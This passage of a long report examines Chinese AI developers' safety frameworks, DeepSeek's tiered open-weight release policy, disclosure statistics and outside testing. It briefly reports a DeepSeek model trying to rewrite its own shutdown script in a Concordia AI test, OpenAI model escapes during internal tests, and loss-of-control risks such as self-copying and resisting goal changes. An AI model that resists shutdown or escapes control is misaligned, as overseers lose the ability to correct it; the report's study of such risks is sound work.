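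Ten of the 13 Western signatories, or 77%, therefore published frameworks, while none of the three Chinese ones did. Three companies make a small sample, but if each had independently had a 77% chance of publishing, the chance that none would publish was only about 1%. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since the Western group includes Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Of the four smaller Western start-ups, Magic and Cohere published frameworks, while France's Mistral and the American company Inflection did not. At that rate, there would be a one-in-eight chance that none of three Chinese start-ups would publish. Size might therefore explain part of the gap, though Zhipu had nine months before the deadline and published examples to work from.

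Zhipu committed to publishing a framework, and on the best evidence it had not done so two years after signing. The Future of Life Institute's sheet from November 2025 lists the framework as published, with implementation in progress. However, METR's list shows none, and the institute's later *AI Safety Index* (2026), based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, says that Zhipu has no published framework. The wording of the November entry matches one of the options in a questionnaire that the Future of Life Institute (2025) gave to companies, so the entry may simply repeat Zhipu's own answer. Zhipu might have an internal document that it considers a framework, but that would not fulfil a commitment to publish one.

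MiniMax and 01.AI joined the signatories only three days before the frameworks were due, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for missing the deadline. But ten months later, METR had still found no framework from either company. In autumn 2025, AI Frontiers also reported that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the commitments. Either company may have published a framework since then.

A company without a framework may still do some safety work. The *AI Safety Index* describes Zhipu as more open than its Chinese peers and credits it with some safety research and preparations for incidents. It ranked Zhipu fifth of nine companies, with a D-, ahead of xAI and Mistral, which both failed. The seven outside experts who graded the companies rated xAI's safety work lower overall than Zhipu's, even though xAI had published a framework with thresholds. They attributed Zhipu's rating largely to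 Chinese regulation rather than to the company's own leadership.

### How well Western signatories kept their word

Western companies published more, but many published late or incompletely. The Midas Project (2025), an American group that monitors AI companies, reviewed the original 16 signatories about a week after the Paris summit and found that most, including Mistral, Meta and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. Meta had a framework by the end of 2025 and Mistral did not, so the group was judging the content of the frameworks as well as whether companies had published them.

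Published frameworks can also promise very little. Stelling and colleagues' *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. The median framework scored about 18%, and a company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would score 54%. Zhipu's failure to publish a framework therefore looks less serious than it would if published frameworks were detailed and binding.

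An older set of promises by Western developers gives a similar result. In 2023, several companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. The average for protecting model weights, one of the more expensive promises, was 17%. Some companies may have done security work they didn't disclose, but the scores are what one would expect if companies were keeping the cheaper promises first.

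Some Western companies have since retreated from their most demanding promise, which was to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the *AI Safety Index* reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped this pledge. Chinese signatories had never published one. A Western critic can fairly say that Zhipu owes a safety framework, but Zhipu can reply that the companies that did publish one rewrote it as their models became more dangerous.

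According to the *AI Safety Index*, some of the weakened pledges now depend on what competitors do. This makes the missing Chinese frameworks matter more in practice, because a Western developer with a conditional pledge can more easily justify carrying on if no Chinese developer has said publicly when it would stop.

### Convergence or cheap words

Singer argued in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging on the same safety practices. Parts of the Chinese commitments use the same language as the Seoul commitments, which Singer thinks directly inspired them. Singer also thinks Chinese policy tends to launch a domestic version of an idea before joining the international one. China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risks, in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI likewise signed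 the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul commitments about six weeks later.

Similar wording is weak evidence of similar commitment, because neither the alliance nor the British government could punish a company for breaking its promise, and companies that signed got some good publicity whether or not they kept it. This applies equally to Western companies.

The domestic commitments may carry more weight than that because CAICT is behind them. Singer points out that working groups led by CAICT officials drew up voluntary recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs a CAICT text might reasonably expect parts of it to become law. It also has an obvious reason to report to CAICT when asked, whereas disappointing the British government has few consequences in Beijing. This would explain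 why 18 companies responded to CAICT and no Chinese company met the Seoul deadline. But the commitments set no thresholds, and if they become law in their present form, the law won't set any either.

Convergence should also have shown up in what companies did next. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at Paris and publish frameworks alongside Western ones. Two signed, but neither had published a framework by the end of the year. Both companies had examples to copy. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework with red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication, and METR offers sample frameworks that any company can adapt. A small team could probably have produced a basic version in a few weeks.

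So the cost of writing a framework was not what stopped them. Publishing a threshold is risky, because a company that crosses it must either delay a profitable model or break its word in public. Chinese companies may also see severe risks as the government's responsibility. The *AI Safety Index* reviewers criticised Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek for deferring to government guidance on highly advanced AI, a strategy they called "complete passivity". If the companies do see it that way, the quickest way to get frameworks from them would be for a ministry to ask.

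Signing the Seoul commitments has been a poor guide to what a Chinese company does. Zhipu signed but had no published framework in June 2026, while DeepSeek, which had not signed, published a risk policy that December. The timing also counts against the idea that Chinese promises depend on Western ones. Western companies were weakening their pledges in the first half of 2026, yet ByteDance still set up its new department and DeepSeek still published its policy. The two companies may have been responding to the accidents and pauses at American developers that summer, or to pressure from Chinese regulators.

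## When would Chinese developers hold back a model?

Of the big Chinese developers, DeepSeek has probably been the most specific about when it would hold back a model. In a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks, published on 3 December 2026, it promised to keep a model's weights private if the model equals the world's leading ones in a dangerous ability, unless an internal analysis shows that the remaining risk is safely below a red line. DeepSeek still intends to publish weights in general, and it sets much lighter conditions for weaker models.

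A day later the summary had disappeared from DeepSeek's website, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a news article based on copies social media users had saved. The article gives no reason for the removal. DeepSeek may be correcting a mistake, or it may have decided that it had promised too much. Until the file returns, it is unclear whether DeepSeek is still committed to the policy, but the summary shows how the company was planning to make these decisions.

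### Four dangers and two ways to release a model

DeepSeek assesses each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Manipulation means persuading or deceiving many people, or swaying a few people whose decisions have great consequences. Loss of control covers models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, seek power or build other AI systems on their own, according to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*.

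The European Union's code of practice singles out almost the same four dangers, and the EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may have written the policy partly with European regulators in mind. If so, its spending on these tests would match Western spending without being a response to it.

In each area, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. Liu notes that DeepSeek treats a model that can deceive people differently from one that also tends to. This distinction makes sense for loss of control, where the danger comes from the model's own behaviour. It is less reassuring for weapons and hacking, because someone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing.

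DeepSeek releases models as an online service and as downloadable weights. It approves the two separately, so a model that passes for the online service doesn't automatically qualify for download (ChinaTechNews, *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI*, 2026). Downloads don't include the service's guardrails, so before publishing a model, DeepSeek also tests it with the guardrails off. In a November test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 12% of the time with guardrails and 40% without them.

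Switching off the filters doesn't remove the refusals that the model learned in training. OpenAI used a harsher test in 2025, before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what a determined attacker could turn it into. A model that passes DeepSeek's test because it refuses to help could still fail OpenAI's after a few days of retraining.

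DeepSeek's other safeguards for published weights are fairly weak. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that the company will publish a model card, set licence and usage terms that cover the four dangers, and watch for reports of problems after release. Criminals can ignore a licence, and DeepSeek has mostly used the MIT licence, which doesn't limit what people do with the software, so it would need to add separate terms or change the licence. DeepSeek also plans to filter its training data and train the model to behave safely, which would probably protect better.

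### How the tiers work

To decide what a model needs before download, DeepSeek compares it with two groups of existing models. One contains the strongest models that anyone can download, and the other contains the world's leading closed models, whose developers offer them only through a controlled service. The comparison puts the model in one of three tiers:

| Tier | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
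|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards (preferably ones that still work after release), a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

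DeepSeek assigns a model a tier in each risk area and ignores its overall ranking, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). This matters because a model that is mediocre overall can still be very good at one dangerous task.

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that is weaker than the best open-weight model at manipulation, at helping with chemical and biological weapons, and in the abilities that could lead to loss of control, but is as good as the best closed model at cyberattacks. It gets L1 in the first three areas and L3 in cyberattack. Because the weights can only be released as a whole, the L3 conditions determine whether DeepSeek can publish them.

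DeepSeek would test the model in all four areas without guardrails. Its experts would then estimate how much harm people could do with the model's hacking ability, given the safeguards that still work after the model is downloaded, and compare the result with the red line for cyberattacks. If the estimate was far enough below the red line, they would record the margin, and the ethics committee would have to approve the release. The model card would list the risk areas DeepSeek had assessed, summarise the results and give the reasons for publishing.

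If there was no such margin, DeepSeek would keep the weights private. Liu reports that it would postpone publication and make adjustments. The policy also allows it to substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. Removing some of the hacking skill could bring the model down to L2, or to L1 if it ended up weaker than the best open-weight model. Meanwhile, customers might be able to use the original online if it passed the separate assessment for online access.

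### Limits that move with the competition

DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other developers have released, so the same model can be in L3 one year and L1 the next.

If the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hypothetical scale of hacking ability and the best closed model scores 80, a new DeepSeek model that scores 80 is in L3. A year later, the best open-weight model scores 75 and the best closed model 95, so another DeepSeek model that scores 80 is only in L2. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 85, DeepSeek can release its model under the ordinary assessment and no longer has to compare it with a red line, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

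A developer that trails the frontier will therefore seldom reach L3. Even if DeepSeek were only six months behind, better closed models would exist by the time it matched today's best. For example, if DeepSeek matches OpenAI's Astra at hacking in mid-2027 and closed models have improved by then, its model will be in L2, even though OpenAI rated Astra's hacking ability Critical.

L2 will probably matter more in practice. If DeepSeek's last model is the strongest open-weight model in some area, any successor that is at least as good in that area will be in L2 or higher. So the company's flagship releases would regularly need a red-line analysis and the committee's approval, while its smaller models would mostly be in L1.

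DeepSeek can reasonably defend relative limits by pointing to marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that of models already available. OpenAI made a similar comparison for gpt-oss and found that the retrained model did not go far beyond existing open-weight models, which contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss.

DeepSeek seems to have considered the objection that small increases in risk add up. According to 程, its risk estimates must record both the marginal and cumulative risk from a release, along with the severity and likelihood of harm and the uncertainty of the estimate. But a cumulative estimate is useful only if someone can refuse a release because of it, and DeepSeek requires neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval for an L1 model.

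Relative limits could also subject DeepSeek to stricter conditions when Western developers slow down. If the best closed model stayed at 80 because American developers had slowed down, while DeepSeek's models improved from 70 to 80, DeepSeek would reach L3 and face its strictest conditions. If American developers sped up again, DeepSeek's next model might fall back into L2. This resembles reciprocity, but it results from how DeepSeek wrote its tiers and doesn't require negotiation or any intention to cooperate.

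However, the effect would be narrow because L3 restricts publishing weights, so DeepSeek could keep training stronger models and sell access to them online. An American developer that delayed training could still lose its lead. DeepSeek could also rewrite the policy once following it became expensive.

### The framework behind the red lines

The policy's red lines should stay fixed while its tiers change. DeepSeek takes the red lines from version 2.0 of Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which any developer can adopt.

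The framework's first version, from July 2025, guides a company through identifying risks, setting limits, testing a model, reducing the risks and assigning responsibility. If a model stays below the yellow lines, the company can release and monitor it routinely. Crossing a yellow line calls for stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and crossing a red line calls for suspending development or deployment.

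DeepSeek uses five red lines across its four risk areas. Each depends on where the model runs, who might cause harm with it, and which of its abilities would make the harm possible, 观察者网 reports. A hacking model might be well below the line on a monitored server open only to security companies that DeepSeek has checked, but over it as a free download, because a criminal gang could run it unmonitored. Considering these factors is more informative than using a test score alone, and it gives DeepSeek a principled reason to offer a model online while refusing to publish the weights.

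It also leaves more room for disagreement, because experts can measure how many practice systems a model breaks into, but they have to guess how many gangs would download it and what those gangs could already do without it. An expert who expects few attackers could find a comfortable margin, while a colleague who expects many could find no margin at all.

Because the framework is Chinese, officials and executives in China can't easily dismiss it as a foreign attempt to slow the country down. If other developers adopt the same red lines, outsiders could compare their decisions much more easily than if each company wrote its own. But Concordia AI helped write the red lines and has also tested a DeepSeek model at the company's request, so a second outside evaluator would make the arrangement more convincing.

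### Who decides, and who would know

DeepSeek has set up an AI ethics committee to oversee the policy, and the committee must approve any open-weight release in L2 or L3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* reports that the committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management and from the security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. China's 2023 rules on ethics review in science also set a minimum of seven members, so DeepSeek might have needed a committee of this kind anyway.

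The committee includes people who can judge a model's dangers and people who would lose by a delay, such as the product team, which wants something to launch. DeepSeek can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. It also promises to keep the staff who evaluate models organisationally independent of those who manage releases, according to ChinaTechNews. This should make it harder for a release manager to pressure a tester, but the two teams presumably still answer to the same chief executive.

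ChinaTechNews also reports that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Suppose a model completes 30 of 40 hacking exercises. With a fixed limit of 25, it would fail automatically, but DeepSeek's experts can still decide that the exercises were easier than real attacks. They might be right, since tests become outdated quickly and a score that seemed alarming in 2025 could be meaningless by 2027. But a company under commercial pressure can nearly always find a reason to dismiss a bad result.

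Outsiders would find it hard to tell good judgement from wishful thinking, because DeepSeek records the safety margin internally and hasn't committed to publishing the full analysis. The model card would give the conclusions and the main reasons. In September 2025 the technology newspaper Digitimes relayed a *South China Morning Post* report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had evaluated its systems for frontier risks without disclosing what it tested or when. Experts attributed such discretion partly to Beijing's sensitivity about AI's dangers, which companies fear could unsettle the market.

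No outside body enforces the policy, and DeepSeek can change it at will. Liu doubts that companies will stick to such rules when safety conflicts with profit. The summary made some users fear the opposite, that DeepSeek was about to abandon open weights, even though its opening lines reaffirm them. Withholding a flagship model would probably disappoint many of the developers who made the company popular.

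DeepSeek is not known to have withheld a model under the policy, but the policy is only two days old. The next release should provide some evidence, because DeepSeek has promised that each model card will confirm that it assessed the model under the policy. A detailed confirmation would show that the company has a working procedure, and failing to include one would count against it.

It could be hard to tell why a developer withheld a model, because companies also keep weights private to earn more from their online services, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max in 2025. A decision by DeepSeek to withhold a model would count as a sacrifice for safety only if the company gave a safety reason and there was some sign that it would otherwise have published the weights.

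### How the policy compares with OpenAI's

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company began rewriting in August 2026, covers much of the same ground:

| Point | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, AI that improves itself |
| Thresholds | A comparison with other developers' models, then red lines | Descriptions of what a model can do, at "High" and "Critical" levels |
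| Main restriction | No open weights in L3 without a documented margin | No release at High until safeguards are sufficient, and precautions during development at Critical |
| Decision | Ethics committee of at least seven | Advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, board committee oversees |
| Competitors' conduct | Limits rise as other models improve | OpenAI may lower its requirements if a competitor releases a High model without comparable safeguards |
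| Use so far | No known case | Restrictions on internal work with Astra |

DeepSeek's list of dangers includes persuasion, which OpenAI removed from its framework in 2025. DeepSeek also deals more directly with open weights, which matter more to its business than to OpenAI's.

OpenAI's thresholds work better than DeepSeek's limits for a model that is dangerous but not new, because a model with Astra's hacking ability counts as Critical even if five competitors have one like it. But OpenAI's thresholds aren't numerical either, and the company needed more than three weeks to decide that Astra had crossed one. OpenAI can also loosen its requirements if a competitor is careless. Unlike DeepSeek, whose limits adjust without an announcement, it promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than that competitor's.

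The bigger difference is in what happens before release. DeepSeek promises to assess models during training, but its policy covers open weights and the online service, so a model that only its own staff use seems to need no approval. Both of OpenAI's escapes in 2026 happened during internal tests or training. A similar accident at DeepSeek could therefore involve a model that its committee had not yet decided on.

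DeepSeek's strictest outcome, a model available online with private weights, is how OpenAI and Anthropic already release their strongest models. It could still be a bigger sacrifice for DeepSeek, whose users expect open weights, than for companies that built their businesses around private ones. But OpenAI has already paused training and delayed a release, and DeepSeek has yet to show that it would accept either.

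### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors can loosen its limits by publishing stronger models, so their precautions affect how strict its policy is. 观察者网 reports that Alibaba and Tencent both recently announced that they will reduce the hacking ability of their advanced models to make open-weight releases safer.

Instead of holding a model back, a developer might remove material about cyberattacks from the training data, or train the finished model to perform worse at them, and then publish the weights as usual. This lets the developer keep its users and avoid most of the delay. But finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding one to fix it, so the model may also become less useful to programmers and security teams. An attacker might be able to restore some of the missing ability with further training, especially if the developer only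 suppressed it.

The two announcements are only commitments so far. Outsiders can partly check them, because anyone who downloads a model can test its hacking ability, but it would be hard to show how much the changes reduced that ability. Alibaba hasn't stopped publishing models. TechNode reported on 4 December that the company had opened another Qwen model.

观察者网 mentions no comparable measure by Moonshot, which publishes the weights of its strong Kimi models. If a Kimi model became the best open-weight model at cyberattacks, DeepSeek could publish any model weaker at cyberattacks as L1, however cautious its committee was.

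## How much safety testing do Chinese developers publish?

Chinese developers have published safety test results for very few of their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, and found published results for 31 of them. Several of the companies have become more open since then. But a company can test a model without publishing the results, so missing results don't prove that a model wasn't tested.

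### DeepSeek-R1

Much of Chinese developers' reputation for neglecting safety comes from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek published the model's weights in January 2025, along with a technical paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), that details how the company trained the model to reason. The abstract mentions that DeepSeek had to fix poor readability and language mixing, but it does not mention safety. The paper does describe an extra stage of reinforcement learning to make the model more helpful and harmless.

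The January version of *DeepSeek-R1* gave no results from safety tests, so readers couldn't tell whether the extra training had worked, how often R1 refused harmful requests, or how easily someone could get around its refusals. Outside companies, including Adversa AI and Chatterbox Labs, ran their own tests and found serious weaknesses.

DeepSeek filled part of this gap in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Its supplement includes a safety report of about 11 pages. The report describes DeepSeek's risk control system and R1's performance on standard safety benchmarks, on DeepSeek's own questions about different kinds of harm, in several languages, and against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals).

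None of the report's five parts focuses on whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The essay *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* also faults the *Nature* article for limited safety evaluations and recommends independent audits.

The report was still a big improvement, and DeepSeek might not have published it without peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek added details about the model's safety in response to reviewers' comments. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that without a norm of sharing such information, it is very hard to evaluate whether these systems pose risks.

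But the report came about eight months after the weights, too late for anyone deciding whether to download R1 when it came out. It also doesn't show whether DeepSeek had test results when it released R1 in January and left them out, or ran the tests only after reviewers asked.

### SemiAnalysis's count

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises SemiAnalysis's figures for the eight main Chinese developers and StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai. SemiAnalysis looked for a published safety result that it could match to a specific model, then checked whether the result was available by the model's launch.

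| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share of 857 |
|---|---|---|
| A published result for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Such a result at or before launch (included in the 31) | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |
| The remainder | 13 | 1.5% |

The 13 remaining releases presumably had some safety disclosure, but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to the model. For example, a developer might have said that it tested a model but not given the score.

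Of the 31 results, 22 (71%) were not available by launch. Late results still help researchers and customers, but they can't show the public that a developer checked a model before releasing it.

The percentages depend heavily on what counts as a release. The nine companies average 95 releases each, far more than the number of major models any of them has built. If a developer publishes a model in six sizes, each in a raw version and a chat version, that counts as 12 releases. A thorough safety report on the largest chat version would cover only 8% of them, although the other 11 are mostly weaker versions of the same model. The count also goes back to 2021, when models could do much less and there was less to test for.

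China Economic Review gives no separate figures for major models, for 2026, or for start-ups and large companies, but the totals show how much difference minor releases could make. If only 100 of the 857 releases were major models, and all 31 results were for those, then 31% of major models had a published result and 9% had one by launch. With 200 major models, the figures would be 15.5% and 4.5%. Even on these generous assumptions, Chinese companies launched more than 90% of their major models without published results.

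The number of results is also low in absolute terms. The nine companies published 31 results in nearly six years, or between three and four each. They published nine results by launch, an average of one each. SemiAnalysis may have missed some documents, but if it missed as many as it found, the share would still be only 7.2%.

SemiAnalysis counted only Chinese companies, so none of this shows how large the gap between China and the West is. By the same count, a Western developer that published a long system card for its best model and nothing for five smaller versions would score 17%, or one model in six. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would count at best as a result published after launch, and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card would probably count as a failure.

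A smaller study that includes both countries suggests that Western developers would also do badly if every product were counted. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes a review of 30 leading AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks with some independence. Most came from the US and China, and only four of the 30 (13%) had a system card written specifically for the agent.

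### What developers publish about their best models

Comparing each company's best model avoids the problem of minor versions. The Future of Life Institute did this for nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2026. It searched each company's public documents for tests in five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or other misaligned behaviour, and manipulation.

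The table shows how many of the five areas each company had published tests in, and whether outsiders tested the model before release. It also gives the grades from the institute's expert panel for risk assessment and for safety overall, with the overall score out of 4.3.

| Company and model | Areas with published tests | Outside tests before release | Risk assessment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
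| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | Yes | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 4 | Yes | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | Yes | C+ | C (2.01) |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 4 | Yes | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | 4 | Not specified | D- | F (0.65) |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | 0 | No | F | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | 0 | No public mention | F | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek, V4 | 0 | No public mention | F | F (0.47) |
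| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | 0 | No public mention | F | F (0.33) |

(The Index gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its tables but C+ in its text.)

The five American companies had published tests in 22 of 25 possible cases (88%), and the three Chinese companies in none of 15. This is much better evidence of a gap than SemiAnalysis's 3.6%, because the institute applied one method to comparable models from the same period. However, the sample is small and leaves out Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

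France's Mistral did no better than the Chinese companies, so not all Western developers publish more safety testing than Chinese ones. A lack of money doesn't fully explain the Chinese results, since Alibaba also scored zero despite being far richer than DeepSeek or Zhipu. The panel did credit Alibaba with disclosing its models' tendency to misbehave more openly than its Chinese peers did.

The quality of the testing also varies widely, which the number of areas doesn't show. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic described mock attacks by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts, who found the model good at drawing together published research but weak at tasks that needed new ideas. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5's answers to 108 laboratory questions with those of 19 people with doctorates. xAI covered almost as many areas for Grok 4.1 as Anthropic did for Claude, but it did much less work, mostly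 short reports of benchmark scores. One panel member said xAI's assessment had "gaping holes".

Zhipu's zero is borderline. The company reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark in assessing the cyber risk of Claude Opus 4.7. But Zhipu presented its score as a measure of the model's ability and drew no conclusion about danger, so the institute did not treat it as risk assessment.

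Zhipu had therefore already paid for at least one relevant test. To turn the score into a safety result, it would have had to say what score it would find worrying and how it would respond. That takes little computing power, but it gives outsiders a limit to hold the company to.

American companies also left important things out. None of the nine companies had published an independent review of its safety evaluations. A human uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task with and without a model's help, and none of the companies reported one for its model in the table. OpenAI told the institute that many OpenAI employees had been using GPT-5.5 before outside testers finished their work.

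American companies now also have a legal reason to publish. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Some of the American lead may therefore reflect legal duties rather than a greater willingness to spend on safety. But OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing long system cards before any of these laws took effect.

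### What the grades add

The overall grades cover much more than published tests. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including governance, current harms and plans for highly advanced AI, and sent the companies a 35-question survey. Panel members then graded the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores to get the overall score.

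The three Chinese companies' grades average 0.74, and the six Western companies' grades average 1.54. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned, account for almost all of that difference. Without them, the Western average falls to 0.77, nearly the same as the Chinese average.

Whether Chinese companies match a Western developer's disclosure therefore depends on the developer. They roughly match the average for Meta, xAI and Mistral, although Meta scores well above the other two. No Chinese company comes close to Anthropic's level of disclosure, but neither do most of its Western competitors.

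Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. This probably makes the grades harsh for everyone and may help companies whose leaders talk about such risks. The graders also judge Chinese companies, which work under a different legal system, so the institute gave them a guide to Chinese rules. The number of areas with published tests depends much less on the graders' opinions.

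Missing information also lowers the grades. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to answer the survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, and neither did two Western companies, xAI and Mistral. A company that does good safety work but doesn't publish it or answer surveys could get the same F as one that does none.

### Changes since September 2026

SemiAnalysis stopped counting on 15 September, just before several Chinese companies became more open. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column from 1 December, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its Hy4 model. The card includes independent evaluations of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. Tencent has thus moved from promising tests to showing a working procedure, but it has not yet shown that it would hold back a model because of the results.

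DeepSeek commissioned an outside assessment of whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group's tests of DeepSeek's latest model found some serious weaknesses as well as improvements on earlier models.

The other changes Thorbecke lists are mainly precautions rather than published tests. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba and Tencent have said they will do the same with their advanced models. Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in stages. Alibaba added guardrails to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. These measures may protect people better than a long report would, but outsiders need test results to judge how well they work.

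A cumulative count like SemiAnalysis's will be slow to show any improvement. If the nine companies published safety results for all of their next 50 releases, the share would rise only from 3.6% to 8.9%, because the total would still include hundreds of old releases. A better measure from now on would be the share of each year's major models that have safety results published by launch day, counted the same way for Chinese and Western companies.

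### Untested or unpublished?

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that public information makes it hard to tell whether a developer has poor safety practices or just discloses little about them. SemiAnalysis's figures have the same limitation.

There is good evidence that Chinese developers run some tests they don't publish. They must file a chatbot with the authorities before opening it to the public, so the companies behind the main chatbots have almost certainly tested them for forbidden content, including what they say about politics, and for other harms that the rules cover. But the institute found no binding national rule that explicitly addresses frontier risks, so a filing is weak evidence that anyone checked whether a chatbot could help make a virus.

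CAICT, the think tank behind the Chinese safety commitments, also tests models but keeps most of the details private. In July 2025 it released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the ChinAI newsletter, explains that CAICT found high risks but made most of the results anonymous. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also means that customers usually can't tell which model has a dangerous weakness, and the developer feels less pressure to fix it.

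The *South China Morning Post* reported that DeepSeek had tested for frontier risks without disclosing it. If so, some of the zeros in the institute's comparison could reflect unpublished tests rather than a lack of testing. Zhipu, by contrast, told the institute in its survey response that it had commissioned no external safety tests of GLM-5 before release.

Most of the missing test results on content that Chinese regulators care about probably exist in company files. There is much less reason to assume that unpublished results exist for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, particularly at smaller companies and for older models.

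The distinction matters for whether Chinese developers match Western spending because testing and disclosure are separate costs. A Chinese developer that spends two months on biological tests and publishes nothing has matched a Western competitor's testing but not its disclosure. An American company deciding whether to delay its own model can't distinguish that developer from one that never ran the tests and so matched neither.

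Results published on launch day are the simplest way to tell that a developer tested a model before release. For older models, someone could ask the developer for its results. A company that had already tested the model could provide dated records and the exact version it tested within days, so a two-month wait would probably mean it was running the tests for the first time.

Some results are too dangerous to publish in full, such as a description of where a model helped with a pathogen. An auditor could read them in confidence and confirm only that the tests took place, when, and what risks they covered. Illinois will require something similar from January 2028, when large frontier developers must hire outside auditors every year to check whether they followed their safety frameworks. CAICT could do a simpler version now by naming the models it has tested for each risk, even if it kept the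 scores private.

Outsiders can also run the missing tests on open-weight models. If a model fails a basic test that any careful developer would have run, its developer either skipped the test or released the model despite the result. A good score is harder to interpret, because the developer may have made the model safe, or the model may be too weak to do much harm.

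## What do outside tests of Chinese models find?

Outside testers have mostly found Chinese models easier to misuse than the best American ones. The gap varies a lot between Chinese companies, and newer models have generally done better than older ones. Some comparisons are unfair to Chinese developers because testers often run American models with filters and Chinese models without them.

### The test that DeepSeek paid for

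DeepSeek itself commissioned one of the newest tests, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment*, which came out on 26 November 2026. Concordia AI, a Beijing group, tested the August version of V4 Pro. The two organisations agreed the fee in advance, so it didn't depend on the results. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no say in the findings.

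The testers measured how much the model could contribute to cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They also measured how well its protections withstood attempts to get around them. They compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

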